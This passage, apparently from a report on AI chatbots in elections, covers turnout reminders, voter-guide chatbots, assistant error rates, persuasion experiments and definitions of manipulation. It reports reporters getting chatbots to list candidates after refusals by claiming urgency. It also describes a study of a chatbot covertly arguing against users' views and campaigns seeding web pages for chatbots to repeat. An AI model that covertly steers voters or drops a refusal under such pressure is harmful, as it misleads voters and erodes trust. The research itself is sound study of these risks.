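| Phone calls by paid callers | People who talked to the caller | +1.66 | +0.74 |
| Letters that use social pressure | Everyone on the mailing list | +2.45 | +1.38 |
| Other letters | Everyone on the mailing list | +0.46 | +0.28 |

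A reminder to vote may be the only one a person gets before a quiet local election, but before a midterm it is one of many. The people who still don't plan to vote in a midterm are also harder to persuade.

The second column matters because the figures for visits and calls cover only people who had a conversation, while the figures for letters include people who threw them away unread. If canvassers in a midterm find one person in five at home, their effect of 3.05 points shrinks to about 0.6 points across the whole list, less than half the effect of a letter that uses social pressure. So although personal contact has the largest effect per conversation, it often doesn't have the largest effect across the whole list. Mann and Haenschen conclude that canvassing and phone calls need very high contact rates to match such letters or text messages, and people answer their doors and phones less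 than they used to.

Text messages can also be personal. In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects*, Schein, Blei and Green studied people who texted their own friends before the 2018 midterms. They estimated that this raised the friends' turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 15.3. Kling and Stratmann studied automated phone calls, which are far less personal, and found that they produced three extra votes for every thousand people called in the 2014 midterms.

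By this reasoning, a chatbot's messages should do little because they come from a program, though Mann points out that people often experience a conversation with a chatbot as similar to one with a person. According to a rival explanation of why contact works, the "noticeable reminder" theory, many people already intend to vote but are busy or forget, so a message works if they notice it, whoever or whatever sent it. A chatbot can certainly send noticeable messages to someone's phone.

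### The Resistbot reminder

Resistbot became known in 2017 for turning text messages into faxes to members of Congress. Mann compared turnout among users who did and didn't receive its voting reminder. In similar unpublished experiments in 2018, Resistbot had found turnout gains that were smaller than Mann's but statistically significant.

Resistbot gave Mann the data and paid him less than $2,500 to analyse them and write a memo for its funders. The contract let Mann publish any result and gave Resistbot no right to review the manuscript. He also put the data and code in a public archive. These arrangements are a reasonable safeguard against a biased analysis, but they can't rule out a wider problem. Political organisations have little reason to publicise experiments that fail, which Mann and Haenschen say leaves researchers with an incomplete picture.

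The experiment shows that a reminder from a chatbot can raise turnout, but an ordinary text message with the polling details might have worked just as well. To find out, Resistbot would have had to send some users the same information without letting them reply.

One experiment with text messages comes close to that comparison. Mann (2019), in *2018 November election warm sms program evaluation*, analysed messages to 1,790,781 people who had used a civic organisation's online tools, for example to register or to get a postal ballot. Some received a link to information about voting. Others had to reply to find out where their polling place was, which made the exchange a very short conversation. In states with in-person voting, the link raised turnout by 0.30 points and the version requiring a reply raised it by 0.49.

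The organisers had expected the extra step to put people off. It may instead have made the message look less like spam, or some of the links may not have been delivered. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that exchanging messages with people works better than sending them an announcement.

### Why Resistbot's effect was larger than that of most texts

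Across all versions, the messages to those 1.8 million people raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points in states with in-person voting. In the three states that mail a ballot to every registered voter, the estimated effect was larger, at 0.75 points, but less certain.

The largest published experiment on election texts, which came out in 2026 and covered about 7.1 million people before the 2018 midterms, found almost the same average. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters for every 1,000 people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Resistbot's effect was seven times as large.

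Part of the gap probably comes from the type of election. There are no midterms in odd years, so Mann and Haenschen would class any election in 2019 as low-interest. They found that effects were 33% to 76% smaller in high-interest elections, depending on the method. If Resistbot's reminder followed the same pattern, its effect in a midterm would be between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The smaller gains in 2018, a midterm year, are consistent with that.

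Texts also raised turnout more when the election was quieter. Mann and Haenschen's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* describes a campaign that texted strangers during the 2018 general election and the run-offs that followed. The campaign raised turnout by an average of 0.26 percentage points in the November election, but two texts before a run-off in Georgia that December raised it by 0.57. The 7.1 million people in the largest experiment appear to come from this campaign, so the two November figures shouldn't count as independent evidence.

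That still leaves a gap between 0.57 and 1.8, and the audience may explain much of it. Resistbot's users had chosen to use a political chatbot. They knew the sender, so they were more likely to open the message and believe its polling-place information. Many had already written to a politician, so they probably wanted to vote but could easily overlook an election in an odd-numbered year. A reminder is more useful to such people than to strangers with no interest in the election.

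Other experiments fit this explanation. VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS voter registration test results* puts the effect of earlier texts at 1 to 3 points among people who had agreed to receive them. Resistbot's 1.8 points is in the middle of that range, so there is no sign that being a chatbot gave it an advantage. But signing up doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the 1.8 million people in the 2018 experiment had also signed up. Mann calls their relationship with the organisation "warm" only in a very limited sense. They had all used at least one of its online tools, but some may have forgotten about it.

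Reminders may also lose their effect when repeated. Vote Forward's *2025 Results* reports that letters encouraging people to vote had no effect on those who had already received letters in an earlier campaign. A chatbot that sends the same reminder before every election may therefore not raise turnout by 1.8 points each time.

### What language models might add

Besides sending a reminder, a language model can explain what a county commissioner does, find out why someone isn't planning to vote, and help that person arrange a time to go. So far, though, researchers have mainly tested whether such chatbots change what people say about voting.

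A Stanford team built a chatbot that answered questions about the 2024 election from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that people who used it said they were more likely to vote. The comparison was demanding because the other group used whichever source of election information they preferred (Stanford Impact Labs, *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*).

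Still, the team measured intentions, and behaviour usually changes by much less. Messages that work in surveys can also fail in a real election. During the 2024 presidential election, researchers studied a public information campaign meant to increase conservative Texans' trust in elections. Similar messages had performed well in survey experiments, but the campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections, according to AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

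Two other projects use surveys to measure turnout. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher found no clear effect on self-reported turnout when Californians used a chatbot to learn about ballot measures. In *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, Eke and colleagues (2026) are studying about 3,000 university students in Benin around the presidential election of April 2026. They gave a third of them a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and another third the same chatbot plus a fact-checking one. The rest are the control group.

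The trial in Benin runs until June 2027. With 1,000 students in each group, it would probably miss any effect on turnout smaller than about six percentage points, which is more than three times Resistbot's effect. The Stanford team is planning another test with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose chatbot answers questions about a voter's own ballot. If the researchers checked the voter rolls afterwards, they could see whether the stronger intentions to vote lead to actual votes.

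Campaigns have gone ahead without such evidence. Companies now sell chatbots that text voters in a candidate's name, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. A person usually writes the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia, a partner at one of these companies, says that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, texting 1,000 people leads to between 5 and 20 conversations of that length.

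These reply rates limit what even an excellent chatbot could achieve. Suppose talking to it raised turnout by 5 percentage points among people who replied, slightly more than a visit from a canvasser does in a quiet election. Across the whole list, the conversations would add only 0.25 to 0.5 points, on top of any effect of the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants to talk, likewise suggest that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage, rather than finding the right way to persuade them.

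A chatbot would still be worth having if it were cheap enough. The 2018 texts to strangers cost about $86 for each extra vote and the texts to subscribers about $11, so the cost depended heavily on the audience. A campaign could use a language model to answer thousands of replies without hiring people to write the answers, but this wouldn't solve the problem of getting people to reply.

### When a neutral reminder helps one side

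Resistbot's reminder told people where and when to vote, not whom to vote for, but its effect on an election still depends on who receives it. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, 90% of whom support one side and 10% the other, and sending them all the same reminder raises turnout by 1.8 points in both groups. That produces 1,620 extra voters for the first side and 180 for the second, so the first side's margin improves by 1,440 votes.

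If a reminder raises turnout by *e* among *N* users, and a share *s* of them support one side, that side's margin changes by *N* × *e* × (2*s* − 1). The reminder would shift the margin by 360 votes if users were split 60 to 40, and wouldn't change it if they were split evenly. If the effect were only 0.25 points, as with the texts in 2018, a split of 90 to 10 would shift the margin by 200 votes. That wouldn't matter in most elections, but it could decide a very close one.

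The formula assumes that the reminder works equally well on both sides and that the people it brings to the polls vote like the other users. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, if a bot's few dissenting users ignored its messages, the shift would be larger.

Resistbot's users probably leaned against Trump. In 2017, Fast Company described the bot in a headline as turning "Your Angry Trump Texts" into faxes. If most users were Trump's opponents, the bot's reminder was not neutral in effect, even though its wording was.

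Some organisations choose whom to contact by their opinions. Before San Antonio's 2025 mayoral election, one campaign tried to raise turnout among unlikely voters who, according to a statistical model, were likely to prioritise climate or the environment. Movement Labs' *Environmental Voter Project San Antonio 2025* (2025) describes messages that used social pressure and asked people to make a plan to vote. Any cause can use this tactic. Shaw, Dun and Heise's *Mobilizing peripheral partisan voters* found that texts raised turnout among evangelical Christians in three closely contested California districts in 2018.

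These campaigns can truthfully say that they only encourage people to vote. They don't deceive anyone or change anyone's opinion, and the other side is free to do the same. But a sender who chooses people by how they will probably vote is trying to influence the result, even if the reminder is identical to one from an election office. To judge whether a reminder is neutral, it helps to ask whether the sender would be just as willing to send it to people who disagree.

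A turnout reminder can favour some parties whatever the sender's motive. Even a government that reminds only young people to vote will help whichever parties young people prefer. A public agency can avoid this by sending the reminder to everyone on the electoral roll, or to a random sample when money is short.

### Can reminders make the electorate more representative?

A good reply to the worry about one-sided effects is that the electorate is already skewed towards people with higher incomes. In the 2020 American election, 39% of people in the lowest-income households voted, compared with 80% in households with incomes of $150,000 or more. LeRoux and colleagues argue that campaigns widen this gap by concentrating on people who have voted before. A chatbot that reached people who had not voted before could make the electorate more like the population. This might help one party, but the current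 gap in turnout also helps one party.

The texts to strangers in 2018 show how hard it can be to separate the two aims. They went to people of colour and unmarried women, two groups that also tend to favour Democrats. The campaign produced 17,586 extra voters. Assuming they split 70 to 30 in the Democrats' favour, that moved the combined margin by about 7,000 votes, spread over dozens of states. The campaign could accurately be described either as fairer representation or as help for the Democrats.

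Reminders don't automatically reach the people who vote least. A message narrows the turnout gap between rich and poor only if it raises turnout more among the poor. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that many campaigns widen the gap, because they mostly mobilize people who were already likely to vote.

Their own experiment in Finland had a better result. Working with the government, they randomly assigned 51,101 people aged 18 to 29 to receive a text reminder or no text before the county elections of January 2022, then checked official records to see who voted. The reminder raised turnout by about 0.9 percentage points, from 30.9% in the control group, and mainly affected people who had been unlikely to vote. Neutral messages worked best. The effect was largest among people who belonged to groups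 with low turnout but were personally interested in voting, which again suggests that reminders work only when people already have some motivation to vote.

People who lived with someone in the text group also became more likely to vote, and this effect was at least as large as the effect on the recipients. A trial that measures only the recipients could therefore miss half of the extra votes or more. The household effect also narrowed turnout gaps among older voters, who hadn't received any messages. However, the researchers could find mobile numbers for only 18% of the people on the electronic register, so the results may not apply to people who are harder to reach.

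The American texts in 2018 also had no effect on turnout among people who scored between 70 and 80 out of 100 on a commercial model of their likelihood of voting. Most of them were presumably going to vote anyway. Texts have more room to raise turnout among people with lower scores, as in Finland.

A chatbot that people have to seek out is more likely to widen the gap. Stanford Impact Labs notes that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides. Caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll in which undecided voters were less likely than committed ones to say they would look for information through any of the channels the pollsters asked about.

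Suppose that 30% of politically interested people and 5% of everyone else use an election chatbot, and that it raises turnout among users in both groups by 2 percentage points. Turnout then rises by 0.6 points among interested people and 0.1 points among the rest. The turnout gap between the groups grows by 0.5 points, even though the chatbot has the same effect on users in both.

An election office could reduce this problem by texting everyone first and using the chatbot to answer those who write back. But many Americans, unlike Finns, have to register before they can vote, so a reminder about polling hours doesn't help those who haven't. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw sent inactive voters a single text asking them to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of those who got the text updated their registration, compared with 4% of those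 who didn't get it.

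## Do chatbots leave voters better informed, or steer them?

American ballots often list minor offices and complicated measures, and some voters now ask chatbots about them. Chatbots that answer from an official guide have helped people find facts, at least while they are using the chatbot. General assistants such as ChatGPT reach many more people but make serious mistakes about elections, and some will suggest candidates if pressed. In experiments, chatbots that researchers instructed to argue for a candidate have changed people's preferences, although a campaign would struggle to get many voters to talk to one.

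### A chatbot that answers from the official guide

California sends voters an official guide to its ballot measures. The 2024 guide was 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each measure. Ash and colleagues built BallotBot, a chatbot that answered only from this guide. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 1,463 Californian voters to use either BallotBot or a web version of the guide. Each participant looked at one of three measures: a higher minimum wage, more local rent control, or tougher penalties for some drug and theft crimes.

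Participants then took a five-question quiz with the chatbot or guide still open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Guide readers answered 75.7% of the in-depth questions correctly. Chatbot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher on these questions and answered each one about seven seconds faster. On basic questions, whose answers were on the first page or two of the guide, the chatbot didn't improve accuracy and made people slightly slower, probably because glancing at the top of a document is quicker than typing a question about it.

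Chatbot users were about half as likely to feel sure of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. But they also gave about half as many wrong answers, and their overall confidence didn't change. The chatbot may therefore have reduced overconfidence by supplying correct answers, without making users better at judging what they knew.

The quiz mainly tested whether people could find a fact, which is a reasonable test of a search tool but doesn't show that they understood the measure. In more than a third of the 6,805 exchanges with BallotBot, participants pasted in a quiz question word for word. A week later, both groups took a similar quiz without BallotBot or the guide and got about 66% of the answers right. The few who had gone back to BallotBot during the week scored about 9 points higher than its other users, and those who had gone back to the guide wrote better reasons for their vote. However,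 the people who went back to either source may have been keener to begin with.

Some evidence suggests that the chatbot made people more curious. When participants looked for answers to their own questions, chatbot users spent 80% longer than guide readers, which Ash and colleagues interpret as engagement. However, they were no more likely to find an answer, so they may have spent some of the extra time typing and waiting. Participants' behaviour at the end of the survey is better evidence of curiosity. When they had nothing to gain from it, 11.6% of chatbot users opened the chatbot for another measure, while 6.8% of guide readers opened the guide for one.

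BallotBot had no clear effect on how people said they voted, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. For rent control and criminal penalties, the estimated effect was a rise of about 9 percentage points each in "yes" votes, but the true effects could be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of more than 20 points. Even a real shift wouldn't prove that the chatbot was biased, because voters who learn more about a measure may have good reason to change their minds.

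### Countering election rumours

Officials sometimes want to change a belief because it is false. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people encounter it in full. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either read an article written by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot. A randomly chosen half received a rebuttal of rumours, such as the claim that non-citizens' votes were deciding elections in Arizona and Nevada. The others received material on another subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that repeated the rumours.

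Prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. About a week later, after the election, the difference was 0.20 points. People also became less inclined to believe rumours on a topic that their article or conversation hadn't covered. Their confidence in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points, but this effect was no longer detectable after the election. By then Republicans, whose candidate had won, had become much more confident anyway.

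The article seemed to work about as well against the rumours as the chatbot did, but the experiment could easily have missed a small difference because only 624 people received an article, while 4,808 talked to the chatbot. The chatbot also had a practical disadvantage, since 31% of the people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages, even though they had agreed to take part in a survey.

The two experiments suggest that a chatbot is more useful when people need different facts. BallotBot helped people find the particular fact each of them needed in a long document. Everyone who hears a common rumour needs roughly the same rebuttal, so an election office might do just as well by publishing it on a page, which would save the cost of a chatbot.

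### How often do general assistants get elections wrong?

Few voters have access to a chatbot like BallotBot, but many use general assistants. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides had found error rates of up to 48%. The article misread the original investigation.

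In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every county in the United States. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, so each guide should have named a congressional district. The chatbots named no district in 48% of cases, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. About 41 of every 100 guides therefore named the right district.

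A guide with the wrong district points people to candidates they can't vote for. Claude and Alexa+ got the district wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity got it wrong least often, but only because they usually didn't give one, which made their guides less useful. Some guides had other errors, such as a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist.

Other testers asked different questions. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* describes their 2,400 prompts, half in English and half in Spanish, which covered ten states and were mostly ordinary questions about how to vote. In October, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists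 Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report of the results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots by Forum AI. The AI Democracy Projects (2024) ran their test in January 2024.

| Source | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | Answers that most of the expert testers rated inaccurate | 50% |
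| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Answers about elections with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | English answers that were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | English answers that were outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Bot Mutiny, on Dewey Square Group | Outdated or inaccurate answers about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Bot Mutiny, on Dewey Square Group | Answers with errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

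The two most similar tests gave close results, 12% and 13.9%. The higher figures mostly come from tests that used older models, broader subjects or stricter standards. Assistants have probably improved since January 2024, though the tests are too different to show by how much.

People can also lose their vote by following an incomplete answer. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the English answers could meaningfully mislead voters. That figure excludes a further 16% that were incomplete or unclear, although the study's scoring rules put an answer in that category if someone who follows it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. Together, the two groups make up nearly three in ten answers that could cause problems for voters.

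Results also varied widely by model and language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for election day. Across all six models, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. Voters who ask in Spanish may also have fewer other sources to check the answers against.

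The models handled false claims better. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions that assumed fraud or other wrongdoing, all six models usually refuted the claim, and none endorsed it more than 4% of the time. This may be because a national rumour about rigged machines attracts many fact-checks, whereas a county's new rule on postal ballots might appear on only one official page.

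Some of these error rates may be higher than a typical voter would encounter. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes or disputes over voting rules, and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic made the same objection about developer interfaces to the Dewey Square study, in which its model Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information a third of the time. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the developer interface with those from the public version and found them similar.

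Chatbots can make fewer errors and still leave out information voters need. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from late 2025 and early 2026. According to CyberScoop, error rates for two models had fallen to zero in follow-up tests in three states. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and the chatbots directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

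None of these tests shows whether assistants leave voters better or worse informed than they would be without them. In the BallotBot experiment, even people using the official guide got nearly a quarter of the in-depth questions wrong, with the text open and money at stake. An assistant that is wrong 14% of the time could still help someone who would otherwise guess or ask a neighbour. Stanford Impact Labs plans to compare a purpose-built voter assistant with general models, which would show how much a specialised tool adds.

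### Why election questions are hard for a general assistant

BallotBot only had to find the right passage in a few pages that officials had already checked. In about 11% of exchanges, it couldn't find an answer and told the user so. A general assistant isn't limited to checked pages. It may answer from its training data, which can predate the latest change in the law, or search the web and pick a site to rely on. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 20% of the English answers from DeepSeek's model were out of date.

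Voting rules vary between states and often between counties, so an answer can be correct for one voter and wrong for another a few miles away. Congressional districts are even harder to identify because their boundaries can cut through a county. A chatbot needs to look up the voter's address on a map to find the right district. If it has only web pages that mention the county, it may have to guess.

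A chatbot can cite a source and still be wrong if nobody has checked the source. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong district and cited myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, told Schaul and Duncan that it was a small test site and that he was "just a guy with a laptop". He has since corrected the page.

Companies can do more to ground their assistants' answers in reliable sources. OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged to use voting information from Democracy Works, although Schaul and Duncan still found significant errors. After they contacted Amazon, it paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides, which is sensible if Alexa would otherwise confidently list the wrong candidates.

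Grounding also has drawbacks. BallotBot could explain what a measure would do, but it couldn't answer questions that the guide didn't cover, so a curious voter would soon need another source. Nor does grounding make a chatbot neutral. California's guide includes arguments from supporters and opponents of each measure, but a party could ground a chatbot in its own leaflets, and the chatbot might then give accurate answers that all favoured one side.

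### From facts to advice

A voter might ask a chatbot who is running for state assembly, then which candidates want stricter gun laws, and finally which of them would suit someone who also worries about rent. The first question has a correct answer. To answer the last one, the chatbot has to decide what evidence to use, how much each issue matters and whether a candidate's promises are believable. The voter may not notice that the chatbot has moved from giving facts to making judgements.

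The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles, Taylor, who asked Claude for help with the mayoral primary. After Claude declined to say whom to vote for, Taylor asked it to find respected progressive groups and suggest strategic options for keeping the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two. Claude then advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. This tactical advice depended on a prediction of how other people would vote, as well as on values. Bass and Raman both advanced to the general election.

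NPR ran a similar test on five chatbots, using invented voters in New York races for offices from governor down to state assembly. According to Bot Mutiny, all five declined to recommend candidates at first. The reporters got past most refusals by saying the voter was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative voter. No chatbot gave a list to the independent voter, who was mainly worried about the cost of living.

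Anthropic argues that Claude's lists only applied the criteria in the prompts. This argument has some merit, because if a voter cares most about abortion rights and asks which candidates support them, an accurate answer helps that person act on their own views. Voting-advice websites have long done this by matching people's answers to a questionnaire with the positions of candidates or parties. But they normally ask everyone the same questions and use a fixed method of matching. A chatbot has no set questionnaire or matching method, so two voters with the same views may get different lists because they phrased their questions differently.

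The sources chatbots use can also vary with the question. When Dewey Square's researchers repeated opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots tended to draw on less trustworthy websites. A voter who asks about an attack advert may therefore get weaker evidence just when they most need it to be reliable.

Chatbots can match voters with candidates without changing many votes. *Chatbot Voting Advice Applications Inform but Seldom Sway Young Unaligned Voters* (Velez, Green and Sevi, 2025) states its conclusion in its title. Direct requests for a recommendation also seem to be rare. Anthropic found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of Claude's American conversations in one week of September 2026. But that was six weeks before the election, and many voters decide about minor races much later.

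### Chatbots that argue for one side

General assistants usually try to avoid taking sides. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that argued for a leading candidate in each of three national elections. Participants rated the candidates before and after the conversation.

The experiment on the 2024 American election had about 2,300 participants. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved voters who supported the other side by about 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in America because voters there already had firm opinions of Trump and had heard most of the arguments.

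These shifts don't mean that the same percentage of people changed their vote, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, as we would expect from the British experiments, but not all of their claims were true. In all three countries, the models arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

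Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than researchers typically find for video adverts. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots directly with campaign material and found no such advantage, though they studied opinions about policies rather than candidates. In their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case.

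The chatbot increased support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video increased it by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained. It made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or an AI. The second experiment compared a newer model with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Again, the chatbot was no more persuasive.

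The comparison within a single experiment is fairer than one with adverts from earlier elections, but it may underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on methods that human canvassers use, such as building rapport and showing compassion. Telling the model to give plenty of facts, which worked best in Britain, might have made it more persuasive than the adverts, though perhaps it would also have made more factual errors.

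### Getting voters to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and had a conversation or watched a video as part of a survey. Researchers call this forced exposure. A real campaign can't make anyone reply, which limits how many votes a chatbot can change, as well as how much it can raise turnout.

The number of votes a campaign gains is the number of people it contacts, multiplied by the share who receive the message properly, multiplied by the share of those who change their vote. If a campaign shows an advert to a million people who all watch it, and 0.1% of them change their vote, it gains 1,000 votes. If it instead texts a million people an invitation to talk to a chatbot, 1% of them have a proper conversation, and 3% of those change their vote, it gains 300 votes. The chatbot gains fewer votes even though it is 30 times as persuasive as the advert among the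 people each one reaches.

The 1% is consistent with the reply rates that a company selling such chatbots gave NPR, but the other numbers are invented. People who reply may also be unusually interested in politics and have firmer views than the voters a campaign most wants to reach.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each person it persuaded, including the cost of finding an audience, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They counted people as persuaded if they changed their opinion about a policy, so each extra vote could cost much more. A campaign might still prefer the chatbot at those prices, but it would soon run out of people willing to talk to one, whereas it could buy millions of advert views in a week. Chen and colleagues therefore concluded that chatbots didn't yet pose a substantial new threat, though they expected the risk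 to grow as more people used them.

Competing messages are another reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. In a typical experiment, one side makes its case and nobody answers. During a campaign, voters hear from both parties, journalists and their families, and a rival campaign can build a chatbot too. If two equally persuasive chatbots reach similar numbers of people, their effects on the result should largely cancel out, but not if only one side can afford a good chatbot or has a large list of people who want to hear from it.

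### Many voters, few assistants

General assistants already have the audience that campaigns lack. Estimates of how many Americans use them for elections vary widely, partly because pollsters ask different questions. Anchor Change describes a poll in which 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Stanford Impact Labs puts the share who learn about elections from chatbots at 10–15%. Schaul and Duncan cite another survey, in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Even that figure may miss people who read the AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as a chatbot.

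An assistant with a hidden political aim could therefore skip the hardest part of persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this possibility with 3,160 participants in *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (2026). Whenever a particular economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

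This is the most reassuring result so far about covert influence. A chatbot that hides its aim has to wait for the subject to come up, and it can't argue too hard without revealing that aim. The open chatbot could spend a whole conversation on one policy. If dense, direct argument is what changes minds, as the British research suggests, then effective persuasion will often be easy to notice.

A small effect can matter if it pushes many people in the same direction. Suppose that 20% of voters rely on one assistant and that its bias makes 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other. That is 0.2% of all voters, but it changes the margin by 0.4 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Joe Biden won Georgia and Arizona by less than that in 2020. The example is pessimistic, because Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy,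 and a vote for president is probably harder to change. Voters who use different assistants might also encounter biases that partly cancel out.

The bias can also come from outside the company. According to Bot Mutiny, campaigns and political influence operations are already writing web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. An operation that gets its claims into a popular assistant's answers reaches that assistant's users, who may trust the claims more than they would trust a leaflet. The Burke County error shows that material from even a tiny website can get into ChatGPT's answers when its owner isn't trying to influence anyone.

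Concentration also makes mistakes easier to correct, because a company can change its chatbot faster than anyone could correct thousands of misinformed neighbours. OpenAI and Amazon both appeared to change how their chatbots responded to requests for voter guides after hearing from The Washington Post. But outsiders have to find the problem before people vote. That is harder than spotting a false television advert, which the other side can see, because each chatbot user sees only their own conversation.

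The experiments on persuasion have mostly dealt with famous candidates and familiar policies, about which voters have plenty of other information. NPR's invented voters also asked about the race for state comptroller, the official who oversees New York's public finances. Many real voters couldn't name either candidate and might hear about them only from the assistant. A short list of names could influence these voters more than eight weeks of quiet argument about an economic policy they already had a view on.

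## When does encouragement toward a good end become manipulation?

A voter who knows nothing about the candidates for state comptroller may pick the one an assistant happens to name first. Philosophers disagree about whether such unplanned influence can be manipulation. They also disagree about open guilt trips, which some consider typical manipulation and others don't consider manipulation at all. They disagree much less about plain reminders, which are usually fine, and about appeals secretly timed for a weak moment, which usually aren't. A good aim can sometimes excuse manipulation, but a chatbot that encourages people to save water or vote will rarely need to manipulate them, because open methods seem to work about as well.

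### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. An influence can be open even if people don't understand every psychological detail of how it works. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials put it there to discourage smoking. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials in the hope that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden, because it would exploit an assumption that people can normally rely on.

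Hidden influence can be manipulative even when it is truthful and kind. Suppose you want to drink less, and your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, without telling you why. If the articles keep you sober, your friends have manipulated you, even though you did what you wanted to do. Hiddenness is the only essential feature of manipulation, but Susser and colleagues add that manipulators work by exploiting weaknesses, and that we should worry more the more closely they tailor their method to one person.

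The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence on people is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". By this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree and can be done openly. For example, a health agency might warn people that a habit triples their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises only from 1 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but the agency has chosen the most frightening way to put it. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves lives. By contrast, truthfully telling people what most others do isn't manipulative, because they can think about that information and decide what to make of it.

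The word "sufficiently" makes Sunstein's definition hard to apply. A friend's cheerful voice can affect us without making us think, and we wouldn't call that manipulation. Barnhill (2016) questions the definition partly because some of our responses properly involve no deliberation. Sunstein includes "sufficiently" to exclude such harmless influences, but he then has to say how much thought is enough. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) later describes manipulation as influence that doesn't "respect" the capacity for reflective choice, which requires the same judgement.

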